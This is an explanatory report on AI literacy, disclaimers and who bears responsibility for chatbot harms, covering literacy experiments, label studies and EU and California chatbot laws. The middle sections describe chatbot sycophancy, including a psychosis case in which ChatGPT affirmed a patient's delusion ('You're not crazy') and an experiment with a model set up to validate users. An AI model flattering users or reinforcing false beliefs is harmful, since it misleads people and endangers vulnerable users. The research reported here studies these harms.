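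Lucas and Lioy argue in *Mapping AI Literacy Frameworks* that frameworks and the metaphors in them help organise how people perceive AI and coordinate what they do about it. In *Turning Schools into AI Testing Grounds and Sites of Extraction*, Robertson and Martini used software to examine the language of OECD and UNESCO documents. A related paper, *Interrogating the Hyperbole Machine*, names three texts: the OECD's 2025 document and UNESCO's frameworks for students and for teachers. The analysis identified the main actors in each text, mapped how they interact and recorded the kinds of action attributed to them.

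Students and AI dominated the documents, which gave teachers and schools little to do beyond basic monitoring. Only UNESCO's framework for teachers seriously tried to define the teacher's role. Robertson and Martini conclude that the documents describe a society being fitted into AI, with students constantly interacting with the systems. They think schools become places where AI is tested and from which its makers extract value, especially in the OECD and EU framework.

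The abstracts of both papers make this argument without the word "responsibilization". The finding about actors is still relevant to it, because a reader may conclude that handling AI is mainly the pupil's job if a document often mentions pupils and AI but hardly mentions the school. However, a list of what students should learn will naturally have students as the subject of most of its sentences, so this emphasis doesn't show that schools have stepped back. To show that, researchers would need to look at purchasing rules, staffing and classrooms. The analysis also used the OECD's 2025 text, so it doesn't show what is in the final version.

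### Workshops in Edinburgh and Norfolk

The word does appear in *Imaginaries of responsible Generative AI in secondary education*, by Ross, Priyadharshini and colleagues at the universities of Edinburgh and East Anglia. The researchers held 16 workshops in mid-2024 with 22 young people aged 13 to 18. Two groups came from mainstream schools, one in Edinburgh and one in Norfolk, and the others from an Edinburgh school for pupils with additional needs. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the young people tried out AI tools, drew maps of the technology they used, made collages and wrote protest placards.

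The participants were good critics of AI in general, but most of their suspicion disappeared when the subject turned to school. They drew AI as a beautiful sphere with something more dangerous underneath, complained that it gave answers without explaining how it reached them, and worried about its energy use and companies selling their data. Yet they assumed that any AI a school used would already be safe, and they did not discuss how schools collect data on pupils. If AI made it impossible to tell who had written an essay, they favoured more supervised exams over changing how schools teach and assess.

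Ross and colleagues set out to bring young people's views into decisions about AI in education, but the results made them doubt their own approach. Pupils have little ability to refuse the technology their school chooses. Teaching them to see its faults could therefore leave them with a worry they cannot act on, and damage their trust in one of the few places where they feel protected. Ross and colleagues ask whether teaching pupils critical literacy "risk[s] responsibilising them" in settings where "this knowledge cannot lead to change".

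This is a warning about a possible effect of teaching, which the workshops did not measure. If anything, the participants had declined the responsibility and left it with their schools. The group was small, and Ross and colleagues recognised that holding the sessions in schools could encourage answers that schools approve of. But the argument about refusal does not depend on the sample size, because a pupil who must submit homework through a particular system has to use it, however well they understand it.

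Ross and colleagues found that nobody had yet explored responsibilisation in connection with AI in education. The nearest work they identified was a 2023 legal paper on "moral responsibilisation" by Torres, who uses the term approvingly for the idea that those who produce AI should accept ethical duties beyond what the law demands. Torres thus places the responsibility on developers, which is almost the opposite of the argument about pupils.

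### Literacy as a way to object

A strong reason to teach AI literacy is that people can hardly challenge a system if they don't know what it does. An applicant who knows that ranking software makes mistakes can ask for a person to review the application. Parents who know what a learning app collects can ask the school why it needs the data, and voters who understand both issues can press for rules. Schleicher wants the framework to prepare students for "active, well-informed participation" in society. The domain on shaping AI can support this if teachers use it to discuss who should control the technology as well as how to design it.

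Critical AI literacy goes further by examining who builds AI, who profits and who is harmed. Some of the approaches Ross and colleagues review also cover the law, including the duties of companies and schools to be open about the tools they supply or use. Such lessons can relieve pupils of responsibility because pupils learn which risks others must manage, for example that a supplier must protect their data, rather than only how to protect it themselves.

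The workshops suggest that teenagers can do this kind of thinking. In one exercise they imagined being students in 2074 and wrote demands to technology companies. But a demand needs a recipient with some obligation to respond. Ross and colleagues point to children's rights in Scotland, where the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child became law in 2024. Schools there have to teach the law accurately and respond when pupils feel the school is not upholding their rights, and an organisation called Enquire can take up their case. A similar route for complaints about school software would answer much of the objection to critical literacy.

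### What experiments have found

A course may also fail to help people tell good answers from bad ones, which is its most basic task. Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) tested this in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. They randomly assigned final-year high-school students to a control group or to a group that read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's suggestions, half of which were wrong.

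Students followed the wrong suggestions 52.1% of the time, and reading the text did not significantly reduce this. Those who had read it were also more likely to ignore correct suggestions. They seem to have become more suspicious in general without getting better at spotting errors. This is understandable, because knowing that a chatbot makes mistakes doesn't help anyone identify which answers are wrong, and students had to solve the puzzle to find out. One short text is a weak form of teaching, and a term of lessons with practice at checking answers might do better. But short texts and one-off sessions are the cheapest way for an organisation to show that it has taken measures under Article 4.

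Literacy may not help people judge their own performance. In *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (2026), Daniela Fernandes and colleagues had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. Participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their results by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy judged their performance less accurately, and a second study with 452 people repeated the findings. The researchers measured literacy but did not teach it, so the results don't show that a course would make people overconfident. People who are confident with technology may rate themselves highly on everything. The findings do make a high literacy score poor evidence that someone can work safely without other checks.

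Both experiments used puzzles with definite answers, so they provide little evidence about literacy as a basis for political argument or about its value for people in distress, which psychiatrists dispute.

### Who can use what they learn

The answers to the four questions differ for recruiters and pupils. Recruiters receive training because Article 4 legally requires their employer to act. The school framework is voluntary for governments, but once a school adopts it, the lessons are compulsory for pupils and a test may follow.

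Both groups gain general information about AI, but may still lack what they need to judge a particular output. A recruiter who knows that rankings can be biased still can't tell whether a particular ranking is, unless the supplier discloses enough about how the software works and how it performs for different groups. Control is a separate problem. If the retailer allows two minutes for each application, even an excellent course won't give the recruiter time to disagree with the software. Article 4 covers the recruiter's skills but not their time or authority. Pupils have even less control, and few alternatives unless the school offers them.

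Ross and colleagues cite a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 78% of American adults trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data, while 61% doubted that anything they did would make much difference. More teaching might raise people's confidence in their decisions, but their doubt about making a difference depends more on whether employers, schools and developers have to respond when someone spots a problem. For high-risk systems in the EU, the delay has postponed much of that obligation until at least December 2027.

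## Warnings: chatbot disclaimers and the dispute over AI-associated psychosis

Nearly all users see the notice near a chatbot's chat box, even if they never read its terms or take a course on AI. In ChatGPT it reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Character.ai, where people talk to invented characters, displays a reminder that the AI is not a real person. The companion app Replika has a warning that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Such notices cost firms almost nothing, but they work only if the user acts on them.

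### The argument against disclaimers

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) write in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* that the notice about mistakes "subtly shifts the verification burden onto users". This describes responsibilization, although they don't use the word. They object to the notice because the chatbot's design discourages the checking it requests. Chatbots regularly produce false statements, and the essay cites a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time. Yet chatbots answer in a confident tone, which makes users less likely to check. They also ask why teenagers can freely use companion apps that are so misleading they need a warning.

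Maitra and colleagues accept that some users have duties of their own. Courts have rightly penalised lawyers who cited cases that a chatbot had invented. A lawyer has the training and databases to check a citation and is paid to do so, while someone asking a chatbot about a rash has none of these advantages.

Their question about teenagers proves less than they suggest, because many acceptable products carry warnings. Paracetamol, for example, is safe at the dose on the packet and dangerous well above it. But safety engineers normally use a warning for the danger that remains after they have improved the design, so a fair test of a disclaimer is whether the firm first made the chatbot safer.

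### A patient who understood language models

In late 2025 four psychiatrists in San Francisco published *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first clinical reports of psychosis linked to chatbot use. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions, which are false beliefs held despite the evidence. The patient, "Ms. A", was a 26-year-old medical professional who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through ChatGPT.

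Ms. A had no history of psychosis or mania, but she had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant. She had just lost 36 hours of sleep while on call. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier, and she wanted to find out whether he had left a digital version of himself for her. During another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" information about him and encouraged it to use "magical realism energy".

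ChatGPT's replies did include disclaimers that it could never replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But the chatbot also listed traces of him online and described "digital resurrection tools" as emerging in real life. As she grew more convinced, it replied, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. She recovered on antipsychotic medication and went home after a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant. Three months later, after more lost sleep, the delusions returned and she spent three more days in hospital.

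Pierre and colleagues suggested studying better sleep, breaks from devices and "enhanced AI literacy" as means of prevention. They suspected that "deification", or treating a chatbot as a superhuman intelligence, was a risk factor, and cited research linking enthusiasm for AI to knowing less about it and seeing it as magical. In their final sentence, they also called for regulation and safer products.

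Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, replied in a letter to the journal in early 2026. He worried that discussing literacy in this way deflected responsibility from developers to users. According to the report itself, Ms. A had extensive experience with language models and understood well how they work. Jutla argued that text conversation gives even people who know better the impression of a mind on the other side, as researchers have recognised since ELIZA, a simple conversational program of the 1960s. Firms strengthen this impression with mystical-looking logos and with executives who compare their products to experts with doctorates. In his view, deification is a predictable result of design and marketing that education alone cannot overcome.

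Jutla compared this to commercial gambling, where the industry steered policy and research towards people with gambling problems and away from its own practices, which encourage those problems. The comparison adds to Garland's account the idea that a firm can have a financial interest in what researchers study. It is imperfect, because a casino profits from every lost bet, while a chatbot firm charging a flat subscription earns nothing extra when a user stays up all night chatting. But as Jutla pointed out, the firm does profit if users trust the product enough to keep paying.

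Joseph Pierre, the report's lead author, agreed that prevention needs changes to products as well as to users' habits. He compared chatbots to tobacco and guns, for which he thought consumers and manufacturers should share responsibility. He noted that such industries had often accepted costly safety measures only after regulation or class actions. Many users complained when OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5, which suggested to Pierre that the flattery that endangers some people also makes chatbots popular. He doubted that firms would give it up voluntarily.

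The two psychiatrists therefore agree on more than it first appears, but they still differ over what needs fixing. Pierre wants less flattery, better detection of mental illness and stronger warnings. Jutla thinks the bigger problem is presenting text predictors as "AI", which a less flattering model would not solve.

A single case can show that something is possible. The psychiatrists had the chat logs, so they could see the replies encouraging the delusion while it formed, but they could not rule out that it would have formed without the chatbot. Lost sleep, the stimulant and what Ms. A called her own tendency to "magical thinking" could all have contributed, and her second episode arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Jutla told Live Science, for *Diagnostic dilemma*, that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause. Causation may also run the other way, because people who are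 already vulnerable may be drawn to intensive chatbot use, as *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* points out.

Jutla's argument about literacy has the same limit. The case of one well-informed patient, Ms. A, shows that knowledge does not fully protect people, but it could still reduce the risk, just as a vaccine can be useful even though some vaccinated people fall ill. Ms. A had also worked with language models but never with chatbots, so she may have understood how the models work without knowing how a long, flattering conversation feels.

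One case also can't show how common the problem is. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a later case report, cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The estimate relies on automated analysis of conversations and can't show how many of these people would have had the same symptoms without a chatbot.

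### What labels change

Several experiments have compared people who saw a label with people who did not. The closest to Ms. A's situation concerns sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter and agree with users. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the user's behaviour as justified. They randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions, with any banner staying above the chat throughout:

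- no banner;
- a notice that the chatbot is AI, not human;
- a notice that it is AI and "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong";
- the same warning, plus a statement that this harms relationships and well-being.

Ibrahim and colleagues found that the plain AI notice had no detectable effect on anything they measured. The two stronger warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither reliably made people less sure they had been right in the conflict, or more willing to apologise or make amends. The researchers conclude that warnings may give "a false sense of protection".

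The contrast between perception and influence is less sharp than the paper's title implies. The statistically significant effects on perceptions were 0.11 to 0.18 of a standard deviation. The strongest warning reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09, which was not distinguishable from zero, though the margin of error includes a reduction of up to 0.20. So the banners might help slightly, but a large benefit is unlikely. Participants probably also knew the information in the plain notice already. It might matter more to someone who had mistaken a chatbot for a person.

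AI labels did little to reduce political persuasion either. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The label named either an expert AI model or a human policy expert as the author, and some participants saw no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label and no label differed by only 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain, even though 94.6% of those who saw the AI label believed it. Calling the AI an "expert" may have offset some distrust, so a label warning of errors could work differently.

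Earlier results were more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people found arguments with an AI label less persuasive. In another, people considered an AI adviser less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. People's opinion of a source is therefore a poor measure of how it affects them. Participants in *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reported that disclaimers had influenced them moderately, yet their trust in the advice averaged 3.94 out of 5.

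Pointing out a particular manipulative tactic may help more than a general warning. This makes sense, since the students in Puppart and Aru's literacy experiment became more suspicious without getting better at spotting wrong answers. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in a chatbot's output. After a debriefing, the 238 people who had used it rated their intention to rely on the advice at 2.81 on average, against 3.63 among 250 people who had not, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. These ratings measure only what people intended, and Ibrahim and colleagues' results are a reason to treat stated intentions with caution.

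### Does individual responsibility crowd out regulation?

Maitra and colleagues also argue that public debate has limited room, so stories about individual responsibility often crowd out stories about collective action. In *The i-Frame and the s-Frame*, Nick Chater and George Loewenstein similarly argue that a focus on individual behaviour has drawn support away from taxes and regulation, and that corporate opponents of such measures have long encouraged this focus.

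Most of the evidence comes from research on climate policy, and some of it supports them. In an experiment described by Carnegie Mellon University, over 70% of participants favoured a carbon tax when it was the only option, but only 55% did when they could also enrol households in green energy plans by default. Hagmann, Liao and colleagues propose in *Costly Distractions* that individual and systemic remedies compete for attention. Across five experiments, people assigned more responsibility to individuals and rated systemic measures as less effective after seeing individual remedies.

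A Japanese study reported that people who ticked off their energy-saving habits on a checklist then gave less support to a carbon tax. Later tests found smaller effects or none. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, found the same effect among 3,182 Americans but no significant effect among 1,599 others. The combined effect across the two studies was about 0.12 of a standard deviation. They found no such effect when they described the tax as a cost to industry instead of individuals.

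*Exposure to individual climate solutions does not reduce support for systemic solutions* (Ghasemi, Almasi and colleagues, 2025) found no crowding out in experiments with about 1,200 people in Iran and Australia. The design differed from that of Hagmann and colleagues, whose participants also had to propose their own policies, which may have brought recently seen remedies to mind. *Experimental evidence on the role of framing, difficulty and domain-similarity* also failed to reproduce earlier findings, as completing one environmental task did not change people's willingness to sign a petition.

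The result most relevant to AI literacy supports the critics. In *Climate action literacy interventions increase commitments to more effective mitigation behaviors*, Goldwert, Patel and colleagues (2025) taught Americans which personal actions cut emissions most. Participants' commitment to collective actions such as voting and marching fell one to two points more than a control group's on a 100-point scale. The lesson had covered only personal actions, and the researchers recommend including collective ones.

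Maitra and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. Crowding out seems to be small and to depend on how people encounter the individual remedy and who would pay for the systemic one. None of these experiments concerned AI, but AI regulation would mostly impose costs on firms, and Sparkman and colleagues found no crowding out when firms bore the costs. The argument may apply better to legislators, who could treat the problem as solved once a warning is compulsory, but surveys of the public don't test that.

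### Laws that stop at disclosure and laws that go further

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable form, although systems already on the market by August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Inside Privacy.

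Article 50 puts a duty on firms, but they meet it by informing the user. The required notice resembles the plain banner that had no detectable effect in the sycophancy experiment. The article is still worth having, because people have an interest in knowing whether they are talking to a person, even if knowing doesn't change what they do. Other parts of the Act go beyond disclosure. One bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm.

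The National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) explains that California's 2018 bot law relied on a notice to stop bots from misleading people about being artificial. The state's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) describes as systems offering adaptive, human-like social interaction. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and they must remind users they know to be minors of this every three hours.

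The law also imposes duties that do not depend on anyone reading a notice. Operators must have a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must take measures against sexually explicit content for minors. They must also report to the state annually from 1 July 2027. A person injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the text reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025).

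The enacted law omits two requirements that appeared in earlier drafts. According to a July 2025 analysis by the California Legislature (2025), one draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps against "engagement-maximizing strategies that manipulate users emotionally". Another version, summarised by the California Assembly, required outside audits with public results. Legislators kept the warnings but dropped the duty on emotional manipulation, which came closest to addressing Jutla's complaint. That fits the crowding-out argument, but industry lobbying or the difficulty of defining emotional manipulation could explain it equally well.

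### What a warning asks of the user

A disclaimer leaves it to the individual user to act, but does little to make them do so. Nobody penalises users for ignoring it, though the terms of use may already make them responsible for the consequences. The firm chooses the wording unless a law such as Article 50 or SB 243 requires a notice.

Whether users can follow a warning to check a chatbot's answers depends on the subject. Checking a train time takes a minute, and a lawyer can look up a case. Flattery is harder to check because users can't look up who was right in a family quarrel, and the best alternative is a friend willing to disagree. A person entering psychosis is least able to follow the warning because the illness impairs the judgement needed to do so.

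A disclaimer on its own does not change what the developer owes. Article 50 adds a duty to inform, and SB 243 adds duties on how operators run their systems. Firms can also change their products without a law requiring it. When Ms. A returned to ChatGPT after her first hospital stay, she found GPT-5 "much harder to manipulate" than the earlier model. This change did not depend on her reading or remembering anything, but it did not prevent her second episode.
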